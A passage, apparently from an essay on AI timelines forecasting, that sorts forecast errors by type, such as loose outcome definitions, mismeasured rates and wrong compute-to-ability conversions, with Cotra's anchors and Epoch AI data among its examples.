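| Survey dates for advanced AI | Loose definition of the outcome | 69 years between two definitions |

The 2022 forecast that good text would run out by 2024 also belongs in the last group, because its definition of usable text was too narrow.

Mistakes in a measured rate are the easiest to correct. If Kokotajlo's compute figure had been wrong, it would have needed correcting by 2024, and within about four years Epoch AI's data showed that Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress was wrong. A wrong conversion from inputs to ability can go undetected much longer, because every input may follow its projected path while the predicted ability fails to appear or appears early. For Cotra's anchors and the Direct Approach, the conversion is the compute requirement,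 which more data on chips or spending cannot test.
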